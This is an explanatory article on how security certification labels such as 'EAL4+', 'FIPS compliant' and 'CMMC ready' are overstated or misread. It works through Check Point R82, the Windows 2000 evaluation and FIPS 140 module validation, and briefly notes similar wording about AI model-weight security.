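# How Security Certification Labels Are Overstated and Misread, and How to Word Claims about AI Weight Security

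## What a security certificate says and what a label leaves out

A security certificate is a formal statement that an examiner has checked a product, component or organisation against written requirements and found that it meets them. Governments back the best-known schemes and often require a certificate from the companies they buy from. The certificate rests on long documents, but advertisements and tenders reduce it to a label of a few characters, such as "EAL4+" on a firewall. Other labels, such as "FIPS compliant" on encryption software or "CMMC ready" on a defence contractor's website, may have no certificate behind them. Sellers sometimes use labels to claim more than anyone has examined. Buyers tend to read a label as a rating of overall security, which none of these schemes provides.

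### One firewall, described twice

On 1 May 2025 the security company Check Point (2025) announced that R82, the software that runs its firewalls, had received "Common Criteria EAL4+ Certification". Eyal Manor, a vice-president, said that R82 "provides verifiable protection for the world's most demanding environments". The company said that two international agreements on recognising certificates supported R82's use in more than 30 countries.

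Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had issued the certificate three weeks earlier. The advertisement gives the grade as "EAL4+", while BSI's *Check Point R82 for Gateway and Maestro Configurations, Version R82* (2025) gives it as "EAL 4 augmented by ALC_FLR.1 and AVA_VAN.4". EAL 4 is the fourth of seven grades of thoroughness. ALC_FLR.1 means that the examiners also looked at how the company handles reported flaws, and AVA_VAN.4 means that they searched for vulnerabilities more methodically than EAL 4 requires. The certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration and is valid until 9 April 2030. BSI adds that the certificate is not an endorsement or a warranty.

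The claim about 30 countries needs a similar qualification. BSI notes that under the worldwide agreement, other countries recognise this certificate only up to EAL 2 plus the flaw-handling component. Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* applies the same limit to any certificate at EAL 3 or above that is not based on jointly developed requirements. The European agreement goes up to EAL 4 but leaves out the deeper vulnerability search, so neither agreement obliges foreign authorities to recognise that search, which is the more demanding of the two components the plus sign stands for.

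Check Point (2025) itself wrote the Security Target, a separate 69-page document that sets out how much of R82 the examiners looked at. The claimed security functions are only some of what the product can do, and a customer who wants the certified configuration must disable the rest. The claimed functions include filtering network traffic, matching traffic against known attack patterns, administrator login and audit logs. The filtering rules cover IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system. The Security Target assumes that the hardware is physically protected and that the administrators are trained and honest. It excludes SmartConsole, one of Check Point's management programs.

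Even the name "R82" is ambiguous. In *BSI Common Criteria EAL4+ R82 Version + Jumbo Hotfix*, a thread on Check Point's user forum, HeikoAnkenbrand asked whether customers could install the company's regular bundles of fixes on the certified version. Malcolm Levy, a Check Point employee, answered that the company does not support this because the certified version is "a side branch" of R82 with code written for BSI's requirements, which the regular bundles might overwrite. Customers who run the general release and patch it in the usual way are therefore not running the software that BSI certified, though this may well be the right choice, since prompt patching has its own value.

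### Six questions

A complete security statement identifies the object and version examined and the boundary of the examination. It specifies the requirements applied, the attacker considered, and how deep the examination went. It also names the examiner and gives the result and the date until which it holds.

| Question | Check Point's press release | BSI's certificate and report, with the Security Target |
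|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Quantum Firewall Software R82 | R82 firmware, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint of the download |
| Boundary | Gateway, management server and load balancer | Firmware of the same components, all unclaimed functions disabled, protected premises, trusted administrators |
| Requirements and attacker | Common Criteria; no description of an attacker | Check Point's own Security Target; attack potential "Moderate" |
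| Depth | EAL4+, with both additions named in the text | EAL 4 with ALC_FLR.1 and AVA_VAN.4; no rating of the strength of the encryption algorithms |
| Examiner | The laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik, under BSI | The same |
| Result and term | Certification received; no end date | Pass; valid from 10 April 2025 to 9 April 2030 |

On this test the press release does fairly well. It names the laboratory and both additions, and it points readers to the official documents. It omits the attacker, the disabled functions and the end date. Much more is lost when the label is quoted alone. Check Point's *What is a Common Criteria Certification?* includes "Check Point R82 at EAL4+" in its list of current certificates and gives a fuller summary further down the page. Someone who copies only that line into a tender has a product name, a version number that fits more than one body of code, and a rough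 idea of how deep the evaluation went.

A seller's claim is overstated when the seller states or implies more than the certificate or assessment behind it covers. The claim's answer to at least one of the six questions is then broader than the documents support. "EAL4+" is not an overstated claim about the certified version of R82. Manor's remark about the world's most demanding environments comes closer. BSI reports that no attack of "Moderate" potential succeeded in the penetration tests. Attack potential is a grade for the expertise, time and equipment an attack takes, and Common Criteria has grades higher than "Moderate". Still, "demanding" is vague enough that Check Point could defend using it.

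A misreading occurs when a buyer infers from a label that a product has a property nobody examined, whether or not the seller encouraged the inference. R82 provides an example. In June 2026 Check Point's *Security Advisory* reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the company's remote-access VPN, which lets staff connect to an office network from outside. Where customers had configured the VPN to use an outdated key-exchange protocol, an attacker could connect without a valid password. R82 was among the affected versions. Check Point knew of a few dozen targeted organisations and had confirmed in one case that an affiliate of a ransomware group had gone further into the network.

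Remote-access VPN is not among the functions in the Security Target, so the flaw does not make the certificate false, nor is it evidence that the laboratory worked badly. A buyer who took "EAL4+" to cover everything an R82 firewall does would still have been wrong, even though nobody had told the buyer anything untrue. NIST's *CVE-2026-16232* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, records another exploited Check Point flaw. This one is in the login process of SmartConsole, the management program that the Security Target excludes.

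### What each scheme examines

Common Criteria is the international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating IT products against a stated set of security claims. Those claims are in the Security Target, which sets out what part of the product the evaluators will examine, against which requirements and under which assumptions. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body such as BSI certifies the result. The Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, runs from 1 to 7 and indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not what the product has to do. Some vendors adopt a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a class of products. Check Point did not use one for this certificate, so another firewall at EAL 4 may have passed an evaluation of quite different functions. This is why the Cyber Centre, Canada's national cybersecurity authority, requires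 on its page *Certified products* that a certificate always come with a certification report and a Security Target. A draft of the standard's first part warns that using the standard with irrelevant security properties or inappropriate products can give "meaningless evaluation results".

FIPS 140 is a US Federal Information Processing Standard that covers only the cryptographic module, the bounded piece of hardware, software or firmware that performs a product's cryptography. A module may be a whole product or, as NIST's *Validated Modules* explains, one component of a larger one. Accredited laboratories test modules, and a validation programme that NIST runs jointly with Canada's Cyber Centre issues numbered certificates. The Cyber Centre regards data encrypted with an unvalidated module as equivalent to plaintext. The standard has four levels and covers 11 areas of design and implementation.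 It has no requirements on the module's supply chain or on the vendor's reliability, reputation or ownership, so nobody assesses these during validation. NIST moves older certificates to a "historical" list, and federal agencies should not use the modules on it in new systems. NIST can also revoke a certificate outright.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, covers the computer systems on which US defense contractors handle sensitive government information. It does not show whether the radio or software that a contractor sells is secure. The Department of Defense created the scheme in 2020 to check whether its contractors protect this information. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the scheme builds on older rules. Since 2016 contractors have had to meet 15 requirements for basic contract information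 and 110 for a more sensitive category known as controlled unclassified information. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that companies did not consistently implement the rules for the sensitive category. CMMC adds verification, for which the department relies on private assessors, and 24 further requirements for the most critical information. The department depends on about 200,000 companies and plans to phase the scheme in over three years.

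### Why buyers need shorthand

Buyers have reason to use labels, because few could evaluate a product's security themselves. For R82, the laboratory ran its own tests on several appliances, repeated part of the developer's tests, and tried attacks that ranged from spoofed network addresses to malformed firewall rules. Even a buyer who reads the published documents carefully sees only part of the result, because BSI lists the laboratory's technical report as confidential. A purchasing officer with twenty products to compare has to rely on somebody's conclusion, and a label is the easiest form of it to use. Economists would call the label a signal, a visible mark that stands in for a quality the buyer cannot observe.

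A claim can be short without being misleading. The Cyber Centre lists eight phrases that vendors use about FIPS 140 and gives its opinion on whether each is an acceptable claim of conformance. It accepts only the phrase stating that the module has been validated and has received a certificate with a given number. That claim is about as short as the seven it rejects, but buyers can use the number to find a public entry with the module's version, its security policy and the current status of the certificate. NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter with the number, and for confirmation that the module provides all the cryptographic services in the product. If the letter doesn't match the entry, the vendor is not offering a validated solution. BSI similarly requires anyone who advertises with its certificate to refer to the certification report and to supply that report and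 the Security Target to customers.

### Four substitutions

When a label doesn't point readers back to the documents, they often mistake depth of scrutiny for strength, a part for the whole, an intention for a result, or resemblance to a standard for conformity with it. These mistakes overlap, and one phrase can involve several of them.

Readers easily mistake the depth of an evaluation for the strength of the product because "level 4" sounds like a score. KVM Switches Online's *Secure EAL4+ Secure KVM Switches*, a retailer's sales page for devices that operate several computers from one keyboard, defines an EAL as "a security rank assigned to an IT product". The page's next sentence is much better, explaining that the level indicates the extent of the testing. But a customer who compares two switches by rank will suppose that the higher-ranked one is harder to break into. The level alone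 cannot show that, because a laboratory can examine a modest set of claims very thoroughly, and a strong product may have had only a light evaluation.

The typical mistake with FIPS 140 is to assume that a module's certificate covers the whole product, since the certified module is so often part of something larger. A vendor can truthfully advertise a validated module even if the rest of the product, including the code that controls when the module is called, was never examined under FIPS 140. The buyer who assumed that an R82 Common Criteria certificate covered remote access made the same mistake.

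The Cyber Centre rejects phrases such as "designed for compliance to FIPS 140" and "will be submitted for testing". A vendor can use either phrase honestly, but they describe what the vendor intended or plans to do, and a module submitted for testing may still fail. Similarly, when a contractor, or a firm that sells services to contractors, uses the phrase "CMMC ready", it expresses confidence about an assessment that may not have taken place.

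The Cyber Centre also rejects the claim that a module "follows the guidelines detailed in FIPS 140". A vendor may have built most of what the standard requires and still not meet it. NIST states that using approved algorithms, even with certificates for those algorithms, does not meet FIPS 140. AI developers use similar wording when they describe the protection of their model weights (the learned parameters, which anyone who copies them can run) as "aligned with" one of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024. A reader can learn from this phrase which document the developer had in mind, but not how many of its measures are in place or whether anyone outside the company has checked.

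## "EAL4+": how a measure of scrutiny is read as a measure of security

An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) describes how a product was examined, and the same product can be examined more than once. According to Microsoft, Australia's evaluation programme certified Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 at EAL1 while the US programme was still evaluating both at EAL4+. Completing the US evaluation would give customers better evidence about the products' existing security functions, and perhaps some fixes prompted by the evaluators, but it would not add new security functions.

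### What evaluators do at EAL4

The evaluators first check that the claims, assumptions and requirements in the Security Target are consistent with each other, because they will measure everything else against it. The developer then provides a description of the interfaces to the security functions, a design that describes individual modules, and the source code. The evaluators trace the claimed functions from the Security Target through the design and into a sample of the code. They read the manuals and check how the developer controls changes, protects its offices and ships the product. They repeat some of the developer's tests and run their own. Finally, they search for vulnerabilities in public sources and in the documents they have read, and try to exploit what they find.

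At EAL2 the evaluators see a less detailed design than at EAL4 and no source code. At EAL5 the developer has to describe the design in a more rigorous notation, and at EAL7 has to describe parts of it mathematically. If a Security Target claims that the product records every failed login, the laboratory tests whether it does at EAL2, and at EAL4 can also look at how the code does it. No level requires the product to lock the account after the tenth failure unless the Security Target claims that too.

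*Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, by the operating-systems researcher Jonathan Shapiro, illustrates this with a deliberately silly example. A buyer needs software that paints the screen black, and a vendor sells software that paints it red very reliably and has an EAL4 certificate to prove it. The software is useless to that buyer even though the certificate is sound. A higher level is a better result if both products passed against the same requirements and those requirements suit the buyer. Otherwise, comparing their levels means little. The US certification body also told buyers that EALs alone do not show how robust a product is, according to *Under attack*, a 2007 Route Fifty article on the scheme.

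### Windows 2000 and its assumptions

The evaluation of Windows 2000 is a good test of how people read the label, because Microsoft publicised it heavily and specialists argued about it in public. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), then a joint body of NIST and the National Security Agency, certified Windows 2000 at EAL4 augmented with ALC_FLR.3, the strictest of three grades for handling reported flaws (*Validation Report*, 25 October 2002). *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (Bekker, 2002) reports that the evaluation took three years and cost Microsoft millions of dollars.

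The baseline for the evaluation was the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999). The agency derived it from C2, a grade in US criteria from 1985. A system that conforms to CAPP identifies its users, lets them decide who may open their files and keeps an audit log.

The agency considered this enough for a well-managed community of users who are not hostile, where attempts to breach security are inadvertent or casual. It did not intend the profile for places that need protection from determined, well-funded attackers, and it warned that the profile does not fully address malicious developers or administrators. The profile also assumes that authorised users cooperate in a benign environment (A.COOP), that administrators are neither careless nor hostile and follow their instructions (A.NO_EVIL_ADM), and that every other system the computer communicates with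 is under the same management and obeys the same security policy (A.PEER).

A.PEER is the hardest of these assumptions to reconcile with how people used Windows, because a computer on the internet communicates with systems its organisation does not manage. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News*, a blog post about later Windows certificates based on the same profile, inferred from A.PEER that a certified system should not be a publicly accessible server.

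Microsoft went further than CAPP. According to Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification, the laboratory also evaluated file encryption, virtual private networking and the directory service that manages accounts across a network. CAPP lists no threats, but the Security Target for Windows 2000 does, including T.SPOOF and T.UNAUTH_ACCESS. These entries appear in sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, a record that software compiled from the public documents. The same record also lists A.COOP, A.NO_EVIL_ADM and A.PEER, so Microsoft added functions to the profile but kept its assumptions of a friendly environment.

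Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria*, a guide for administrators, listed functions the laboratory had not evaluated: the certification authority, e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions and Terminal Services, which let people use a Windows machine remotely. The certificate applied to Service Pack 3 with one further fix, on particular Compaq and Dell machines, under prescribed settings. The guide concluded that Windows 2000 was "securable" rather than secure, which seems right.

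Yet the same guide lists the seven levels and then says they are useful for the relative level of security each one defines. This mistakes a measure of scrutiny for a measure of security, even though the writer had clearly worked through the documents. The guide also overstates what flaw remediation covers. It says, qualified by "as I understand it", that ALC_FLR.3 means nobody need re-evaluate Windows 2000 after each security fix. ALC_FLR.3 covers Microsoft's procedures for tracking flaws, correcting them and telling customers, but it does not extend the certificate to the patched version.

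### From press release to headline

Microsoft's press release (2002) gave the full grade and explained the augmentation as "Systematic Flaw Remediation", but left out CAPP and every assumption about users and attackers. It also described the laboratory's work as "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". The sec-certs record lists the component ADV_IMP.1, which at the time required the developer to supply source code for a selected subset of the security functions. A laboratory can examine a subset thoroughly, but most readers would take that phrase to mean that it had examined all of Windows. By the test of the six questions, the press release overstated the depth of the evaluation.

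The same day, Microsoft (2002) published an interview that began by saying Windows 2000 had received "the highest level Common Criteria Certification" for the broadest set of real-world scenarios of any operating system. Common Criteria has three levels above EAL4. The claim may be defensible if it is about breadth and level together, but on level alone Windows 2000 was at best tied with earlier products. Redmond Channel Partner's table shows Sun's Solaris 8 at EAL4 in November 2000 and a security product for IBM's AIX at EAL4+ a year before that.

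Mike Nash, the vice-president in charge of Microsoft's security unit, acknowledged in the interview that certification does not mean a product is free of vulnerabilities. But he added that it gives a higher level of assurance "that the product is secure", which slightly misstates what the evaluation showed. The evaluators had gathered evidence that certain functions worked as the Security Target described them. Whether the product was secure depended on what those functions were and who was attacking.

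Retellings of the news left out the qualifications. The subheading of the newswire version of the press release began "Achieves Highest Level of Security Evaluation". Gutmann (2002) forwarded it to a cryptography mailing list under the subject line "Windows 2000 declared secure", quite possibly with irony. The trade press headline *Windows 2000 Passes Security Test* (Galli, 2002) is true in a sense, but it doesn't indicate that the test covered a defined set of requirements or that Microsoft had helped to choose them.

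Shostack (2002), writing on the mailing list, had the impression that most people commenting on the certificate did not know what an assurance level was, or that other levels existed. He expected a rival to seek EAL5 certification and advertise "Certified Stronger than Windows 2000!" This is one specialist's impression of press and online comment, so it doesn't show how common the mistake was among software buyers.

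### Shapiro's critique and the reply

Shapiro's essay became the best-known attack on the certificate. Risks Digest (2002), a long-running forum on the dangers of computer systems, carried it on 5 December. He first criticized CAPP, translating its assumptions into advice to customers: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and don't install software unless you completely trust its developer. He conceded that CAPP was the most complete profile for operating systems then available, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better off.

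His other complaint was about EAL4 evaluation, which he compared to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks a number. He wrote that an EAL4 evaluation "is not required to examine the software at all". He concluded that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show, with reasonable confidence, that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

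The complaint about CAPP is well supported, since it follows almost directly from what the National Security Agency wrote, but the complaint about EAL4 is overstated. Besides ADV_IMP.1, the evaluation record lists ATE_IND.2, under which the evaluators run their own tests, and AVA_VLA.2, under which they search for vulnerabilities independently of the developer.

Rick Smith, who had been through several evaluations, agreed in Risks Digest six days later that EAL4 was not an especially strong statement, particularly with this profile. But he wrote that a developer does have to show that the numbers are correct, through extensive testing that covers all of the security requirements. Shapiro had compared buying EAL4 software to buying a house without an inspection. Smith replied that if the Security Target says the drapes are flameproof, an EAL4 evaluator has to try to burn them, which home inspectors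 rarely do.

A month before his harsher and better-remembered essay, Shapiro (2002) wrote on the mailing list that the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 was "significant and meaningful", because at EAL4 the evaluators examine the design documents and check whether they address the requirements. "To achieve EAL4 you actually need to have a design", he wrote. Five years later Route Fifty was still reporting that evaluations up to EAL4 covered only the development process and the documents, not the software. Some critics therefore thought EAL4 assessed only paperwork, while some readers mistook it for a rating of security.

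Smith and Shapiro also disagreed about whether levels above EAL4 were practical. Shapiro was not neutral, since he ended his essay with EROS, a research system he was building and expected to reach EAL7 eventually. Smith thought EAL4 was the highest level anyone would see for a large commercial product, though he did not apply that limit to small products such as smart cards. He argued that evaluators were still learning what to prove about a system at EAL7, and that mathematics could model only a tiny fraction of what people rely on Windows to do.

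Peter Neumann, who moderated the digest, added that organisations seeking an evaluation set the criteria for it themselves. This is fair for the Security Target, in which Microsoft chose what to add and what to leave out, but not quite right for CAPP, which the National Security Agency wrote.

The number 4 confused even specialists. Hughes (2002) told the list that the documents looked inconsistent, since CAPP specified EAL3 and Microsoft had announced EAL4. Shapiro at first called this a contradiction. In another message, Shapiro (2002) wrote that he could not see how NIAP could properly have issued an EAL4 result, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood. Luman (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, explained that a profile sets the minimum level and a developer may ask for a deeper examination against the same requirements. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the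 Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, later complained that people kept linking to Shapiro's essay whenever Common Criteria made the news, but thought that Shapiro had the general idea and that people often overstated what an EAL shows about a product's security.

### The same label in 2005

In December 2005 Microsoft (2005) announced EAL4 certificates, again with ALC_FLR.3, for six products that included Windows XP with Service Pack 2 and editions of Windows Server 2003. The press release repeated the phrase about exhaustive testing at the source-code level almost unchanged. The operating systems were again evaluated against the CAPP profile, which the press release again did not mention.

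A Microsoft employee blogged about the news within moments, in *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*. The rest of the title describes the certificates as "a measure of how secure" the two systems are. The post ends by saying that configuration, operation and maintenance are equally important. That caveat is sensible, but it doesn't correct the title's misreading, because even a perfectly configured system with an EAL4 certificate has only the functions in its Security Target.

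In *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification*, Schneier (2005) quoted a news report that EAL4+ was the highest level granted to a commercial product. He asked whether the certificates proved Microsoft's commitment to secure software, as one of its directors claimed, or proved that EAL4+ "isn't worth much". A reader corrected the report by pointing to the XTS-400, a commercial system certified at EAL5+. Route Fifty counted 186 validated products in 2007, including 90 at EAL2, 53 at EAL4, three at EAL5 and two at EAL7.

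The belief that EAL4 was the highest level plausibly began as a shortened version of an accurate statement, that EAL4 was the highest level most vendors then had reason to seek. Microsoft's *Overview* explained that the levels above EAL4 are for products built with specialised security engineering, so EAL4 is the highest level at which other products ought to be evaluated. The international agreement of the time also stopped at EAL4. A vendor who went higher would have to deal with each government separately, and Shapiro thought that going higher brought no further marketing benefit.

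Darren Moffat, writing from Sun's perspective, told Schneier's readers that Solaris had an EAL4+ certificate against CAPP and a second profile for role-based access, which limits what each administrator can do. Trusted Solaris 8 had a certificate against those two profiles and a third, for systems that label information by sensitivity. The Windows certificate covered only CAPP. All three could advertise "EAL4+", although Sun's two systems had met requirements that Windows had not. Moffat added that the certified configuration was not the default on most systems, including Sun's.

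Another reader, Ray Potter, defended Microsoft, writing that the company was meeting demand from the many government customers who insisted on CAPP. He had a point, because vendors will supply a label that buyers require, whatever its assumptions. According to TaoSecurity, US departments had been under orders since July 2002 to buy only evaluated products of certain kinds for national security systems.

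### What the plus sign can stand for

For Windows, the plus sign stood for a flaw remediation requirement, ALC_FLR.3. Customers use a product for years after its evaluation ends, and most probably gain more from prompt fixes than from a closer review of its design. But ALC_FLR.3 doesn't affect how hard the evaluators try to break in.

The chips in electronic passports also commonly have certificates at "EAL4+". On these certificates, the additions marked by the "+" include AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding vulnerability search in the standard. Evaluators grade attacks using the methodology that accompanies Common Criteria, which gives each attack points for five things it requires.

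| What the attack requires | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; more than six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Opportunity to reach the product | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
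| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-built 7; several kinds of custom-built 9 |

The evaluators add up the points, and the total determines the attack potential. To pass each grade of vulnerability search, the product must withstand attacks up to a certain total.

| Total points | Attack potential | Least demanding search at which the product must withstand it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 |
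| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3, which is part of plain EAL4 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 20 to 24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

An attack that takes an expert (6 points) two months (7), with restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4), scores 21, which rates it High. If the evaluators find that such an attack works, an operating system at EAL4 with flaw remediation still passes, as does a firewall with AVA_VAN.4, such as Check Point's R82, but a product with AVA_VAN.5 fails. An attack that a proficient person can carry out in two weeks with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access scores only 5, and any of these products would fail if the attack worked against it.

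Smart cards have their own version of the points table, because a thief can take a card home and because finding an attack may need a laboratory while repeating it may not. Evaluators score these two stages separately and add the scores together. A card passes AVA_VAN.5 only if every workable attack they find scores at least 31 points. The totals in the two tables are therefore not comparable point for point, but the attackers still clearly differ. In one case the attacker is a person with moderate skill and a few weeks, and in the other it is a team with specialised laboratory equipment.

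The card isn't necessarily the better product. A passport chip does very little, so its makers can defend it against strong attackers, though researchers have found serious flaws in certified chips too. An operating system is harder to defend because it has to run whatever its owner installs. But a purchasing officer who sees "EAL4+" twice in a tender will assume that the two products went through much the same evaluation. Writing out the additions, as BSI does on its certificates, takes only a dozen characters. With a bare plus sign, each reader has to guess what was added. The same notation has since appeared in AI, where Google has used the phrase "Security Level 2+".

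### "Evaluated" without a certificate

Another shortening of the claim changes who vouches for the result. A laboratory evaluates a product and a national body decides whether to certify it, but "evaluated" and "certified" sound interchangeable to people outside the field. In Britain, the difference mattered to everyone who paid by card.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two widely used terminals into which shoppers typed their PINs. They showed that a fraudster could tap the line between the card and the terminal, in one model with little more than a bent paper clip, and capture the PIN and enough account data to make a counterfeit magnetic-stripe card. The banking industry had a scheme for describing terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated", but the British certification body had not certified them.

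The word "evaluated" may have been literally true. But the terminals had no certificate, so no public authority had checked the laboratory's work, and the evaluation reports were not open to outsiders. Retailers and cardholders could not look up what the laboratory had examined or which attacks it had tried. A persistent reader can at least trace "EAL4+" to a Security Target, whereas "evaluated" gave readers no document to consult. Its credibility came from the name of a public scheme whose checks the terminals had not been through.

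### The retreat from assurance levels

Governments have responded to the weaknesses of EALs in different ways, and each response has cost buyers something.

The United States went furthest in moving away from the levels, starting with NIAP in about 2009. sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d* records that the National Security Agency's profile from the Windows 2000 evaluation was archived in December 2009. NIAP now accepts products for evaluation only against its approved Protection Profiles. A product must match its profile exactly, and the profile also sets out the tests that the laboratory must run. Recent versions of Windows are certified against the US profile for general-purpose operating systems and have no EAL.

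This deals with the red-paint problem. Two operating systems on the American list have met the same core requirements, whichever laboratory examined them, and neither has an EAL number that could be mistaken for a score. It also reduces the paperwork that vendors used to complain about. But the profiles usually require only AVA_VAN.1, which covers resistance to Basic attacks, and evaluators generally do not read source code. NIAP does not give credit for a deeper examination, even if a vendor wants one or a buyer would pay for it. A product cannot be evaluated this way if no profile exists for its type.

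The international agreement followed in 2014, when a revision lowered the limit for mutual recognition from EAL4 to EAL2 with flaw remediation, the limit that now applies to R82's certificate. Until then, every member government had to honour the others' certificates up to EAL4, which gave laboratories an incentive to be lenient. Shapiro told Route Fifty that vendors who could not get what they wanted from one evaluator were going to another, and Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that some foreign laboratories were easier than the American ones.

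Governments no longer have to accept in-depth evaluations that they cannot check. Buyers have lost a common standard, because an EAL4 certificate now counts for more in some countries than in others, although the label is the same. Vendors with customers in several regions may need more than one evaluation, which adds cost.

The European Union's Common Criteria scheme kept the deep examinations but changed the label. Vendors have been able to apply for certificates under the scheme since February 2025. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which are determined by the vulnerability search. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 count as "substantial", and AVA_VAN.3 and above count as "high". This improves on the EAL in one important respect, because the label now depends on the strength of attacker considered in the evaluation, and flaw remediation alone can no longer make a product look stronger.

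The EU's Cybersecurity Act describes its "high" assurance level in terms of state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. That description fits a passport chip with AVA_VAN.5 much better than an ordinary EAL4 product with AVA_VAN.3, which requires resistance only up to Enhanced-Basic attack potential, two grades lower. Both products are rated "high", so a buyer who needs to know which kind of attacker the evaluators considered has to check the AVA_VAN number on the certificate.

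## "FIPS compliant", "FIPS inside" and "FIPS validated": how a tested part stands in for a whole product

A buyer can start checking an "EAL4+" claim from the product's name. Under FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules, the certificate often belongs to a component the buyer has never heard of, which another company may have written. Sellers mostly use one of three phrases to describe how their product relates to the tested part.

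### What the phrases mean

NIST defines all three terms in its FAQ. A "validated" module has passed the laboratory's tests and the programme's review, and has a certificate number. A product labelled "FIPS 140-3 Inside" contains an unaltered validated module. Its maker may advertise the module but may not call the product itself validated. A "compliant" product has not been through validation, but its vendor believes it meets the requirements.

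By NIST's definition, "compliant" means that the programme has never confirmed that a product complies with the standard, though most people would expect the word to mean that it does comply. NIST nevertheless lets vendors use the word, and allows "Inside" in the same sentence. This adds to the confusion, because a product can be "compliant" by NIST's definition without containing any validated module.

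The Cyber Centre, NIST's Canadian partner in the programme, is stricter. It rejects the claim that a module "meets all the requirements of FIPS 140", which is roughly what a vendor believes when it calls a product compliant. It also rejects the claim that a module has been independently tested to comply. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because NIST describes what vendors may say and the Cyber Centre advises buyers on what to accept. But a vendor can follow NIST's rules and still make a claim that the Cyber Centre tells buyers to disregard.

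### Why one word can decide a sale

When a US federal agency requires cryptographic protection for its data, the cryptography must be validated. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats unvalidated encryption as plaintext, as the Cyber Centre does.

This rule sets what an agency may count as protection; it doesn't show that unvalidated encryption is mathematically weaker. If two products correctly implement the same algorithm with keys of the same length, their encryption is equally hard to break. But the agency can't easily tell whether an unvalidated product implements the algorithm correctly, because badly encrypted data can look as random as well-encrypted data. A blanket rule saves the agency from arguing this with every vendor.

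In *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53*, Vaughan compares the requirement to Van Halen's demand for a bowl of M&M's with the brown ones removed, which showed whether a venue had read the whole contract. Validation is similarly easy to check, and Vaughan argues that a supplier who misses this requirement gives no assurance about the rest of the policy.

Validation has a large effect on sales. ICMC's *FIPS 140 Validation Process*, a set of conference slides, advises anyone who wants to sell to the US or Canadian government to get their cryptography validated, and notes that agencies require validation when buying VPNs and authentication tokens. The chief executive of EnQuanta (2026), a company announcing its own certificate, called FIPS 140-3 "the gating requirement" for many federal, defence and business sales. A vendor that honestly describes its product as "compliant" may therefore lose a contract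 to a vendor with a certificate, so it benefits if the buyer mistakes "compliant" for "validated".

People who know the plaintext rule well may also wrongly conclude that a product with validation is protected, because the rule counts cryptography without validation as no protection.

### A VPN appliance with a validated module

Suppose a company sells a VPN appliance, a box that encrypts traffic between an office and its remote staff. Its engineers build in another supplier's validated software module without altering it. The module's validation leaves much of the appliance unexamined. According to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an engineering blog post, validation covers approved algorithms and their correct implementation, key erasure and power-up self-tests. At levels 2 to 4 it also covers physical tampering with hardware.

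| Part of the appliance | Covered by the module's certificate? |
|---|---|
| The module's approved algorithms, self-tests and key erasure | Yes, for the listed version and operating environment |
| Other algorithms that the module also offers | No |
| The appliance's own code, including its calls to the module | No |
| Keys while they are outside the module | No |
| Administrator accounts and access rules | No |
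| A second encryption library, for instance for the administrators' web page | No; it needs its own certificate |
| The module in another version or on another platform | Not automatically; NIST has rules for moving software to similar platforms |

The third row is probably the most important. The appliance might derive its keys from a default password, or skip the check on who is at the other end of the connection, and the module would still perform every operation correctly. NIST says there is "no assurance" that a product uses its embedded module correctly, because validation does not cover this. The Cyber Centre, however, says that buying a validated product "ensures the vendor implemented the product correctly". That is defensible if "product" means the module, but a purchasing officer thinking of a VPN appliance will take it to mean the appliance.

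Customers can also switch off the configuration that the laboratory tested. According to 808bits, a sales engineer said that over 90 per cent of customers who buy one company's FIPS-enabled hardware security modules (devices that store and use keys) run them with FIPS mode disabled. The figure is weak evidence because it comes from one employee's remark, reported second-hand.

The company in this example may advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside" with the module's certificate number. It may call the appliance "compliant" if it believes the appliance complies. It may call the appliance "FIPS 140-3 validated" only if it submits the whole appliance as the module and receives a certificate for it. Some vendors submit whole products. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 2026 includes entire product lines, such as Cisco's 8200 Series routers, alongside narrower entries such as "VMware's VPN Crypto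 Module". A certificate for a whole router covers a wider boundary, but the laboratory still tests only against FIPS 140.

Marketing can easily present a module's validation as the whole product's. Embedded Computing Design's *Digi DAL OS Solutions Gain FIPS 140-3 Validation* (2026) begins with the validation of cryptographic modules across Digi's routers and servers, but by the end it refers to "FIPS 140-3 validated solutions". It also mentions that customers can enable the FIPS functions through configuration, so a customer who buys the router must still enable them before relying on them.

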